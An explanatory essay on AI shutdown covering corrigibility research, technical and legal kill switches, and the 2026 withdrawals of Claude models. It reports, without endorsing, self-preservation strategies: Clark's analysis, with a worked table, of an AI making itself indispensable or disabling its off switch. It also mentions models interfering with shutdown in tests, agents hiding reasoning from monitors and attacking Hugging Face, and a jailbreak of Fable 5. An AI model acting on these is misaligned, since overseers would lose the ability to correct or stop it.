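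Caution is also separate from respecting people's wishes. Carey and Everitt examine a property called non-obstruction, which roughly means that the AI wouldn't stand in people's way even if they changed their minds about what they wanted. They show that obedience and vigilance are enough for this, as long as the change of mind doesn't make people less vigilant. An AI could therefore be completely non-obstructive even if people couldn't give it up.

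Even a cautious AI may be hard to switch off at a particular moment. Suppose the hospital's software has brought benefits worth 100, and withdrawing it now would cause a loss of 80. If it stopped today, the software would have left the hospital 20 better off over its whole life, so it can pass the test. But the hospital can't use those past benefits to hire new nurses, so its managers still face a loss of 80.

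Whether an AI is cautious, meaning that shutting it down would be harmless, depends on the people using it as well as on the AI. The same software could be safe to shut down in a hospital that has kept enough trained nurses and unsafe in one that hasn't. A supplier therefore can't certify that shutdown will be harmless by testing the product alone. A product that is safe to shut down when a hospital buys it may no longer be safe five years later, even if its code hasn't changed.

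Designers can still improve how a system stops. Carey and Everitt mention an AI running an electricity network, where cutting the AI's power could be dangerous. Ideally, they write, an AI that shuts down should stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. For the ranking software, this might mean giving the nurses an up-to-date list of waiting patients before it stops, but the nurses must still be able to take over.

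An orderly handover may not be enough if AI runs critical infrastructure. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' legal duty to regulate AI, warns that shutting down such AI may be impossible without disrupting civilisation.

Researchers can't just tell an AI to be cautious, because what counts as cautious depends on what people value. Carey and Everitt describe an algorithm that pursues a goal subject to all three requirements. But the algorithm would need an accurate measure of human values, and developers who had one could just build an AI to maximise it. They suggest borrowing methods that favour actions with small or reversible effects, which don't require full knowledge of what people want. These methods may not detect dependence, though. For example, the software can rank each patient in a way that is easy to reverse, while the hospital decides on its own to stop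 training nurses.

### Whether a useful AI prevents its own shutdown

An AI that wanted to stay on might find it easier to become indispensable than to fight its operators. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a mathematician's preprint, compares four ways an AI could respond to the risk that people will override it. The AI could comply, make itself indispensable, influence people's reasons for intervening, or remove their ability to intervene. Becoming indispensable lowers the chance of an override without any hostile act, but the AI has to work at being useful, and the plan fails if people build substitutes.

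Clark gives a formula for comparing these responses but no numbers, so the ones below are invented. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people will switch the AI off, which would set its goal back by 100. If it simply complies, its expected loss is 20.

| | Becoming indispensable | Disabling the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 60% | 60% |
| Loss avoided if it succeeds | 15 | 20 |
| Cost of trying | 3 | 3 |
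| Chance that it provokes a shutdown | 1% | 40% |
| Extra loss if it does | 80 | 100 |
| Expected gain over complying | 9 − 3 − 0.8 = 5.2 | 12 − 3 − 40 = −31 |

An AI could eliminate the risk of being shut down by disabling its off switch, but people who caught it trying would probably shut it down. Being helpful would be a safer way to avoid shutdown, because people rarely shut down a system for that. An AI that was helpful for this reason would look exactly like one that was just good at its job.

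The argument covers only an AI that regards its goal as settled and sees no value in correction. Clark accepts that researchers disagree about how common such systems are, and that an AI unsure of its goal may prefer to defer to humans, as in the off-switch game.

An AI can become indispensable without planning to. A hospital can come to depend on ranking software that has no view about its own future, just as users can grow attached to a chatbot. Knowing an AI's intentions may therefore be of little use in predicting how hard it will be to remove.

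Usefulness alone doesn't stop people from switching off a harmful system. Suppose the software is worth 60 to the hospital, then develops a fault that brings its total value, benefits included, down to −50. If the nurses have kept their skills, switching it off returns the hospital to 0, so the hospital does. If the nurses have lost those skills and switching it off would leave the hospital at −80, the hospital keeps using the harmful software because its fallback is now worse.

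Useful systems tend to weaken the fallback, because staff get little practice at working without reliable software. So whether an AI "prevents" its shutdown by being useful depends partly on what happens to the alternatives. Clark distinguishes earned trust from what he calls capture. An AI has earned people's trust if they can still intervene, have an accurate view of what it does, and decide to leave it on. It captures them if it lowers the chance of intervention by degrading their information, their options or their ability to coordinate. By this test, software that ranks patients well has earned the nurses' trust. Software that advised managers to cancel the nurses' training because the training was no longer necessary would take away an option, even if the advice was true.

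Definitions of corrigibility differ in how far they cover this case. Thornley's agent must not try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button, so it could not cancel the training in order to stay on, but it could cancel it to save money. Soares and colleagues want an AI to preserve its programmers' ability to shut it down. Read broadly, this could include preserving the staff and skills that make a shutdown bearable, though their wording is about an AI that modifies itself or builds new systems.

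Several technical proposals aim to make an AI indifferent to whether people switch it off. They would remove its motive for becoming indispensable, but people could still come to depend on it as a side effect of its work. When Carey and Everitt analyzed what two of these methods could guarantee, they had to assume separately that the AI would be cautious.

### When an AI should accept shutdown

It isn't obvious that an AI should always shut down when told to. A car, for example, shouldn't stop in the fast lane because a toddler has pressed a button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the right behaviour depends on the circumstances, and focuses on the circumstances that matter most for arguments about human extinction. He asks for an AI that shuts down on request when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, doesn't try to prevent such requests,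 and is otherwise competent.

Thorstad doubts that building an AI that accepts shutdown is as hard as many researchers believe. Thornley's first theorem concerns what an agent prefers before anyone has spoken to it, and Thorstad thinks a request changes those preferences. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI that hears an urgent request to stop also learns that something may be badly wrong, which gives it a reason to comply if it cares at all about people's wishes. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, but Thorstad considers this evidence too limited to show that they would do so when a catastrophe was at stake.

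Thorstad's argument is most convincing for an AI that already cares somewhat about people, and less reassuring about one that has only learned to appear to care. But if he is right, getting an AI to obey a shutdown request may be the easier part of the problem, and people's reluctance to make that request becomes relatively more important.

Thorstad also drops Thornley's rule that an agent must not try to cause its own shutdown, since we might want an AI to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Such encouragement could help people who had missed the danger, but not the hospital that already knows U is −50, because a warning wouldn't reduce the losses from stopping.

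Restricting the problem to existential catastrophe leaves out most of the cases where dependence matters, such as faults in a hospital's software. It also does not resolve the case of a society that could not survive without an AI. Leaving the AI on and switching it off might then both be catastrophic, and people would still have to choose between them even if the AI obeyed every request.

Making an AI accept shutdown can also make it less useful, a loss that Thorstad calls a safety tax. He discusses agents trained to have no preference between longer and shorter lives. In a simple computer game, an agent collects coins and can press a button to extend the game from two moves to five. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. The trained agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, so it collects fewer coins on average. Thorstad thinks we should know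 how serious the danger is before we accept this loss. Companies competing for customers may be unwilling to accept it at all.

A newer proposal claims to avoid the tax. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes a way to convert nearly any goal into one that accepts correction. The method works roughly like this:

1. The designers give the AI a way to refuse corrections at no cost, so it has no reason to spend effort blocking them.
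2. They estimate how well each possible action would serve the original goal if the AI did refuse.
3. They reward the AI by that estimate even if it accepts corrections, and add a small bonus for accepting.

Suppose an AI has to reach a target but may receive a shutdown signal on the way. Going straight there while refusing the signal is worth 10, and a detour to disable the signal is worth 9. If the AI gets a bonus of 0.1 for accepting the signal, going straight there while accepting it is worth 10.1 and becomes the best choice. The AI works as well as before until someone stops it.

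Hudson tested the method in small simulated worlds. Hudson also tested a version on language models that used only written instructions, and it greatly reduced the models' attempts to hide reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down. The proof assumes that designers can calculate the best behaviour for the original goal, which they can't do exactly for complicated tasks. Hudson says that the method covers only the first of Carey and Everitt's requirements. The original goal would have to lead the AI to keep people informed and make shutdown harmless.

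### An AI that switches itself off

An AI might also stop when the people who depend on it want it to continue. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down, an idea that other researchers had also explored. Its designers would put the shutdown button behind a barrier that only a dangerously capable AI could get through. A weaker AI, unable to reach the button, would pursue its secondary goal of being helpful. A stronger one would get through and switch itself off before doing any damage, much as a safety valve opens when the pressure in a boiler gets too high.

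One attraction of this design is that it doesn't depend on people to act. Conitzer points out that approaches based on obedience rely on people to judge correctly when to shut an AI down and then to do it, even though they may be tempted to keep enjoying its benefits.

But he also describes how the design could go wrong. A very powerful AI cannot reach the button, and meanwhile it helps people with so many things that they come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival. Then one day it works out how to switch itself off. Nobody has decided that the benefits of stopping it outweigh the losses, and the AI may have been doing no harm. If it was worth 60 to people and stopping leaves them at −80, they lose 140 overnight.

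A small yearly risk could add up as people came to depend more on the AI. If the AI had a 2% chance each year of finding a way to the button, the chance of it doing so within 20 years would be about a third. People would probably grow less worried over that time, since each year without a shutdown would make the AI seem more dependable.

Conitzer asks whether people could go back to slightly older AI systems that hadn't found a way to switch themselves off. They might, if the damage from the shutdown wasn't too immediate. But if the newer AI had switched itself off because of some change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, the older systems might also be able to do so. People would then need a fallback that didn't involve AI, or at least not AI with the same goal.

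He suggests building the barrier from puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves. The AI would then be more likely to switch itself off during testing, before anyone relied on it. This would help if the delay came from the time needed to solve a puzzle, but not if a later discovery made an impossible puzzle easy.

People would also have to leave the AI off. Conitzer worries that they might turn it back on and put the button further out of reach, which would defeat the button's purpose as a safety valve. A laboratory testing a new model could leave it off and investigate, but a country whose hospitals and power stations had just stopped working would be under great pressure to restart it quickly.

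## Technical means and legal authority to stop a system

In the off-switch game, the robot has one switch, which the person can reach. But a commercial AI model runs as many copies, on computers that may belong to several companies. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* warns that there is "no single plug to pull". Anyone who wants to stop a model first has to find out what is running and who controls it.

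### Four ways of deploying a model

| Deployment | What has to stop | Who can stop it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model served from its developer's data centres | Every running copy, or all access to them | The developer, sometimes with the cloud companies that host it | Anything customers are already doing with its answers |
| A model inside another firm's software | The software's requests to the model | The developer or the software firm, and sometimes the user | The software, perhaps with a different model |
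| An agent that has sent instructions to other systems | The agent, its access to accounts, and its pending instructions | The agent's operator, and whoever runs each of the other systems | Orders, scheduled jobs and other agents |
| An open-weights model | Every downloaded copy | Whoever runs each copy | Any copy whose owner refuses to stop it |

A model running in its developer's own data centres is the easiest to stop. Customers reach it through accounts, so the developer can refuse new requests without touching the machines. To stop the model completely, the developer also has to halt requests in progress and the copies its staff use.

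The effects of stopping a model are harder to trace when it runs inside other software. Suppose the hospital's ranking software sends each patient's details to a general-purpose model run by an AI company. If that company blocks the model, the result depends on how the supplier wrote the software. It might show an error, so that the nurses take over. It might list patients in order of arrival without telling anyone. Or it might send the details to a rival company's model. The hospital would then be using a different AI without having decided to, and perhaps without anyone having tested it on the hospital's patients.

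If only the ranking is faulty, the supplier can withdraw its own product without affecting the model's other users. A government order requiring the AI company to stop the model would affect all of them.

An agent is an AI that carries out a task in many steps by operating other software. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials (passwords and digital keys) the agent needs. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but the product presumably can't block a password the agent has stolen from elsewhere.

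The developer of an open-weights model can't recall copies that others have downloaded, but a government could order businesses in its jurisdiction to stop using them, and most would probably obey.

Under a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, advanced chips would run only with a valid licence, so withdrawing the licence would stop any model running on them. Axios reports that such mechanisms exist but need hardening against attack, and that countries would have to coordinate to build them into all cutting-edge chips. Older chips would keep working, and an owner who lost a licence could no longer use the affected chips for harmless work either.

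### Actions that outlast the model

Stopping an agent prevents further actions but does not undo earlier ones. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent sends 200 orders an hour to a wholesaler, which ships each order two hours after receiving it. At 9:00 the agent starts ordering the wrong dose of a medicine. A pharmacist notices at 12:00, and the hospital stops the agent at 12:30. By then the wholesaler has already shipped the wrong orders it received before 10:30.

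By then the agent has sent 700 wrong orders. The wholesaler has shipped 300 of them and will ship the other 400 unless somebody cancels them. The hospital has to contact the wholesaler, send back the deliveries and check whether any patient has received the wrong dose.

In software engineering, a compensating transaction is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund for a payment. Many actions cannot be offset well. For example, apologizing for leaking a medical record does not make the record private again.

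Stopping at the wrong moment can also do damage. If an operator stops an agent that has deleted patient records from an old database but not yet saved them in the new one, the hospital may lose them. Engineers can prevent this by making the agent finish or reverse its current step before it halts, though a malfunctioning agent may not be safe to leave running even that long.

A delay of minutes can matter because an agent's completed actions accumulate. According to Axios, OpenAI changed its procedure after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

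This rule makes stopping the default, so nobody has to persuade others to stop the agents while they keep running. It would still allow the hospital's agent 100 more wrong orders. OpenAI wants shutdown to become fully automatic for severe problems. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but this is the company's own estimate, made after it had studied the attack.

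An automatic stop also depends on monitoring that reliably detects misbehaviour. Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks designed for the test. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten tests and caught only 8 in all ten. These attacks may have been harder to detect than ordinary misbehaviour, but an AI trying to avoid a shutdown would presumably choose ones that are hard to detect.

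### Why reliable services are slow to stop

Engineers make a service reliable by running it in several places, so that a failure in one doesn't interrupt it. Suppose a model runs at five sites, any of which could handle all the work, and each site is up 99% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all five are down at once is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion.

Suppose the operator wants to stop a model that runs at five sites, any one of which can keep the service going. If each site independently has a 95% chance of shutting down within an hour, the chance that all five do is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With 20 sites it is about 36%.

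Automatic recovery also makes a system harder to stop. Many services include software that replaces failed copies of the system, and it may replace a copy that someone stopped on purpose. The operator has to turn off this software first, which is easy to forget in an emergency if nobody has practised.

One solution is to make every copy of the system renew its permission to run. A copy that can't renew its permission stops by itself, even if the operator has lost contact with it. But if the computer that grants permission fails, the whole service can go down. If permission lasts 24 hours, a dangerous copy may run for up to a day after the operator decides to stop it. If permission lasts one hour, the copy will stop much sooner, but a failure of more than an hour will shut down the software in every hospital that uses it. Licensed chips would involve the same trade-off.

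### What the laws and bills provide

Someone with the technical means to stop a model may still refuse to do so. Lawmakers have differed on who should have the legal authority to make them do it.

| Measure | Status | Who decides on a stop | Trigger | Provision for dependent users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Enacted, but applies from December 2027 at the earliest | The people overseeing the system | Their own judgement | The system must halt in a safe state |
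| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | The developer | Conditions in the developer's safety plan | The developer had to consider disruption to critical infrastructure |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Bill introduced on 23 July 2026 | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A serious incident outside testing | Notice where practicable, and possibly a move to a backup |
| US AI Emergency Button Act | A senator blocked a fast-track vote on 16 September 2026 | The developer | An AI becomes uncontrollable | None in its sponsor's description |
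| Governor Newsom's order | Signed on 18 September 2026 | Nobody, because it only commissioned advice | None | None |
| California's November 2026 proposals | Need legislation | State officials | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Officials must use the least restrictive measure that works |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including software that ranks emergency patients. The people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Under other articles, a hospital must suspend a system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and national authorities can order a dangerous system off the market.

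Stopping in a "safe state" should keep patient records from being left half-moved, but the hospital still needs nurses who can rank patients by hand. The next article of the Act suggests backup systems to make high-risk AI robust, so the supplier has to build in both a quick stop and redundancy that can make the system harder to stop.

SB 1047 would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Its critics included OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports complaints about "technically infeasible requirements". That objection would have been strongest for open-weight models, but the final bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled.

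SB 1047 also addressed dependence. It would have required a developer shutting down a model to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But a developer could have considered that risk carefully and still left a power company with no replacement for the model.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) goes into much more detail. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it after the attack on Hugging Face. It would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing, if the company that offers them to others earns at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such a company to act after any of these incidents:

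- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- the system conceals its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. This exclusion could cover the attack that prompted the bill, since OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation. The government might argue that the test ended when the agents broke into another company's computers, but the bill doesn't make clear whether it did.

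Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, not the government, would carry out a shutdown order, and inspectors could then check that it had complied. The company would have to keep the model's weights and operating records so it could restart the model or investigate what had happened.

The bill addresses dependent users more fully than the other American measures do. When officials write the rules, they must consider a graduated response, which could start with slowing a model or disabling one capability. It could also include moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model, though an earlier version may have the same fault. Officials need not require these steps, and an emergency order only has to be proportionate.

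The company must also tell users about an order, as far as practicable, and explain how it might affect them. The bill lets only the company appeal. It can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, which does not suspend the order, and can go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A hospital that relied on the model would be notified but could not appeal under the bill, even if it knew better than anyone how the order would affect patients.

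A company that disobeyed an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue was more than $11.5 billion in one quarter of 2026, or about $126 million a day, so a company that earned most of its money from one model might lose less by paying the fine than by obeying. The government could also sue, and a company would be more reluctant to defy a court.

#### The Senate bill and California's proposals

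The Senate bill leaves the decision to the companies. Its sponsor, John Kennedy, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul objected that a broad requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as a delay.

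The size limits in the House bill address part of Paul's objection, since few prescribing tools earn $500 million a year. But a small tool that runs on a large company's model would stop working if the government ordered that model shut down, even though the tool's maker had no duties under the law.

Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, but after the attacks by AI agents he asked state agencies for advice on several of its ideas. His order set a deadline of 16 November for determining whether a kill switch was feasible, but did not require one, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026).

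The resulting report recommends that the state be able to halt a model immediately. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the state could use this power if a company refused to contain the model itself. The company could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime unless a judge suspended it. Officials would lift the order once the imminent danger had passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The House bill has no rule for ending an order.

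California's proposals would also require developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. The House bill requires developers to maintain that capability but does not mention drills. Under California's proposals, developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the 15 days the state allows now.

The requirement to use the least restrictive measure should protect users who depend on the model, but officials can choose well only if they know who relies on it and for what. The developer may not know either. California has no such shutdown power today, and its legislators can start proposing bills on 7 December.

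Governments sometimes act against AI systems under laws written for other purposes, as the US did in 2026 when it issued an export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Britain's refusal of a domestic switch

In September 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the state order an emergency shutdown. He argued that regulators and the security services have no specific power to order one quickly. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, raised the idea in the House of Commons, where members of several parties supported it.

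The UK government rejected the call for a "kill switch" on 11 September. In LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026), a spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government also said that companies are responsible for making their products safe. It was considering whether the most serious risks might need further targeted and proportionate measures.

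Whether its main reason is a good one depends on where the danger comes from. Write f for the fraction of the expected harm to Britain that a domestic stop would remove. The stop is worthwhile when

f × pH > C

If a model in a British data centre gives British hospitals bad rankings, f is close to 1, and it doesn't matter that the model is still running in other countries. If an AI in an American data centre attacks British banks, f is close to 0, and blocking British customers from using it would disrupt their work without stopping the attack. The government's reply is convincing about the second danger but barely addresses the first.

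The need for a new legal power varies by type of system. Britain's health regulator can already order unsafe medical devices off the market, so the gap in legal authority is probably widest for general-purpose models that no single regulator covers. Ministers might be able to use their general emergency powers under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but they would have to write the regulations during the emergency.

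Some sceptics object that a switch would come too late. Arab48's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "زرّ إيقاف" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026) reports their argument that people took months to discover some attacks by AI agents, and that those attacks were largely over by then. A legal power to stop an AI can't help against an attack that nobody has noticed, but it could help with a visible danger that continues for weeks, such as a faulty model that a company refuses to withdraw.

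Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told British politicians that a domestic off switch would do little to protect them from superintelligent AI built in the United States, according to TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. Arab48 reports that he still thinks having switches is better than not having them. He wants Britain to focus on persuading the United States to adopt rules that slow AI development.

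### Dangers of the switch itself

An attacker could use a switch that stops a model everywhere to harm everyone who depends on it. An accident in July 2024 suggests how much damage this could do. A faulty update from a single security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted hospitals, airlines and banks around the world.

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing 1,000 units of harm, and an off switch would prevent it half the time. Suppose also that any stop, justified or not, causes a loss of 20. The switch then saves 0.01 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 20) = 4.9 a year on average, so it is worth having if the yearly chance of a wrongful stop is below 4.9/20, or about 25%. If dependence raises the loss from a stop to 300, the switch saves only 3.5 a year, and the chance of a wrongful stop must be below about 1.2%. As people come to depend on a system,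 its switch needs much better protection against hackers and mistakes.

Governments might also misuse the power. In January 2011 Egypt's government cut off nearly all internet access for several days during mass protests. A government could similarly turn off an AI service that its critics used, or threaten a company with a shutdown to win concessions on something else. The House bill requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult two other officials and report to Congress, but not to get a court's approval first. Requiring that approval would make misuse harder, but getting it could take longer than the emergency allowed.

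Even an honest official with a fairly accurate alarm will get many false warnings if real emergencies are rare. Suppose one day in 1,000 brings a real danger, and the alarm catches 90% of these dangers but also sounds on 1% of safe days. It will give three or four false warnings a year, and only about one warning in 12 will be real. If a real danger would cause 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm after a warning is about 83 units. Withdrawing the system completely, at a loss of 300 units, would therefore do more harm than the official expected it to prevent.

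A partial stop can still be worthwhile. If disabling one capability causes a loss of 15 and prevents 60% of the harm, it prevents about 50 of the 83 in harm expected after each warning, a net benefit of about 35. This is the best argument for the graduated response in the House bill. Officials who can slow or restrict a model can act on weaker evidence than officials who can only turn it off, who may wait too long because they fear the disruption.

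A partial stop also answers some technical objections. Developers can't recall open weights, and Semafor points out that a clever model might copy itself elsewhere or disable its switch. But neither problem justifies leaving developers unable to stop the copies they control. As a supporter quoted by Congressman Lieu's office argues, no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can stop even those copies.

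People may trust an off switch too much. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that rules aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A hospital might likewise let its manual procedures lapse because the supplier has promised a reliable off switch, but staff would still need those procedures to rank patients once the system was off.

Tests can correct some of this overconfidence. A developer that stops a model at one site may find that recovery software restarts it, or that an important customer's product fails without warning. But the developer learns little about a complete stop by shutting down one site for an hour while the others take over, because customers may not notice.

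## Two orders to withdraw Claude models in 2026

The US government twice ordered people to stop using Claude models in 2026. In February the Pentagon, which had used Claude since 2024, gave itself six months to remove it and took just over seven months. In June the government restricted two models that had been on sale for three days, and Anthropic cut off every customer within about a day.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

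Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using either model, whether they were in the United States or abroad. About 24 hours later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that both models were off and that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the directive.

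The government had ordered only a partial stop, under which American citizens could legally have kept using the models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government was worried because researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same code.

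Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted to sell the model again. But if it was right, the government had removed a model that was little more dangerous in this respect than the models it did not remove. The company also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The models came back in stages:

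| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The directive arrives, and Anthropic disables both for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the partial clearance on 26 June to "significant progress" in dealing with the risks. By then, Anthropic had worked with officials on a classifier, a smaller AI that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time.

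#### What users lost

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Most had presumably been using one of these the week before, so they had little to relearn. They may have had fewer new models to choose from at rival companies, because the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

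Nobody seems to have measured the disruption. In a National Law Review guide, a law firm warned that companies could face interruptions if their software sent requests to Fable 5, especially if the software adopted the latest model automatically. A company with that setting could have started relying on Fable 5 without anyone there deciding to. The law firm also told companies to check whether a substitute model needed new testing or a customer's agreement before they sent it the same work.

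British users had no warning either, as a legal article on Mondaq points out. Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibits and exclude liability for any losses, so customers had to bear any losses from the government's decision themselves. The article imagines an accountancy practice that uses an AI agent to take on new clients. The practice might manage without the agent for a few days, but losing it for weeks could be disastrous. By that standard, 19 days would have been serious for a firm with no substitute.

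Fable 5 was also less convenient when it returned. The new classifier blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and sent them to Opus 4.8. People who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer for it. Subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on it until 7 July and had to buy credits after that, although this limit may have been unrelated to the order.

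The suspension was temporary, and most users could switch to another model while it lasted. It is good evidence that a developer can quickly stop a model it runs centrally. It provides little evidence about dependence, because hardly anyone had had time to build anything around the model.

### The Pentagon's order

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. When the department ordered Claude's removal, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on its classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

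The withdrawal order grew out of a contract dispute. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would exclude it as a risk to the military's supply chain. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

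Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave agencies like the Pentagon six months. A little over an hour later, Hegseth said he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that the company would keep providing its services for up to six months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

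Sources disagree about when the formal designation followed:

- Military Times, in an article by Reuters, gives 3 March, when Hegseth made his written determination.
- Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the department formally notified the company on 4 March.
- CBS News gives 5 March.

The California court dates the memo instructing commanders to 5 March, while CBS News dates it to 6 March. The memo gave commanders 180 days, which would have ended on 1 or 2 September, whereas six months from Hegseth's announcement ended on 27 August.

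#### The memo and its exemptions

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed the memo. It covered all Pentagon systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had to stop using Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work by the same deadline. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and she would consider one only for mission-critical work that directly supported national security operations and had "no viable alternative". Units requesting an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

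This rule let the units that depended most on Claude ask to keep it longest. That makes sense if the main worry is interrupting operations, but it would be a poor rule for a dangerous system, because the system would stay where a failure could do the most damage. No source reports how many exemptions Davies granted, if any.

The six months need explaining too, since officials called the risk unacceptable but planned to live with it until the end of the summer. A delay can be reasonable if preparation makes leaving much cheaper. Suppose replacing a system at once would cause a loss of 300, and replacing it after six months' preparation would cause a loss of 80. If the system does an expected harm of h each month in the meantime, waiting is better when

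6h + 80 < 300, which means h is below about 37

A phase-out therefore suits a risk that builds up slowly, but not a system that could do enormous damage next week. The Pentagon behaved as if Claude posed a fairly low risk each month, or as if losing it at once during a war would be very harmful, and both may have been true.

### Why staff were slow to leave

Many people who worked with Claude at the Pentagon didn't want to lose it. One contractor told Reuters that career IT staff hated the order because they had finally got military users comfortable with AI. The contractor thought Claude was the best model available and said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

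Some of the obstacles were the ordinary difficulties of switching software. The military uses Maven, a platform from the software company Palantir, for intelligence analysis and targeting. Two people told Reuters that Maven contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software around another model. Developers also expected to lose agents they had created to search large amounts of data.

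Replacement systems then needed certification before they could run on military networks. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, said this could take 12 to 18 months, which is two to three times as long as the deadline allowed.

One official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this." In some cases, staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in programs such as Microsoft Excel, a task Claude had done for them. The official called the change wasteful.

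Others delayed. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

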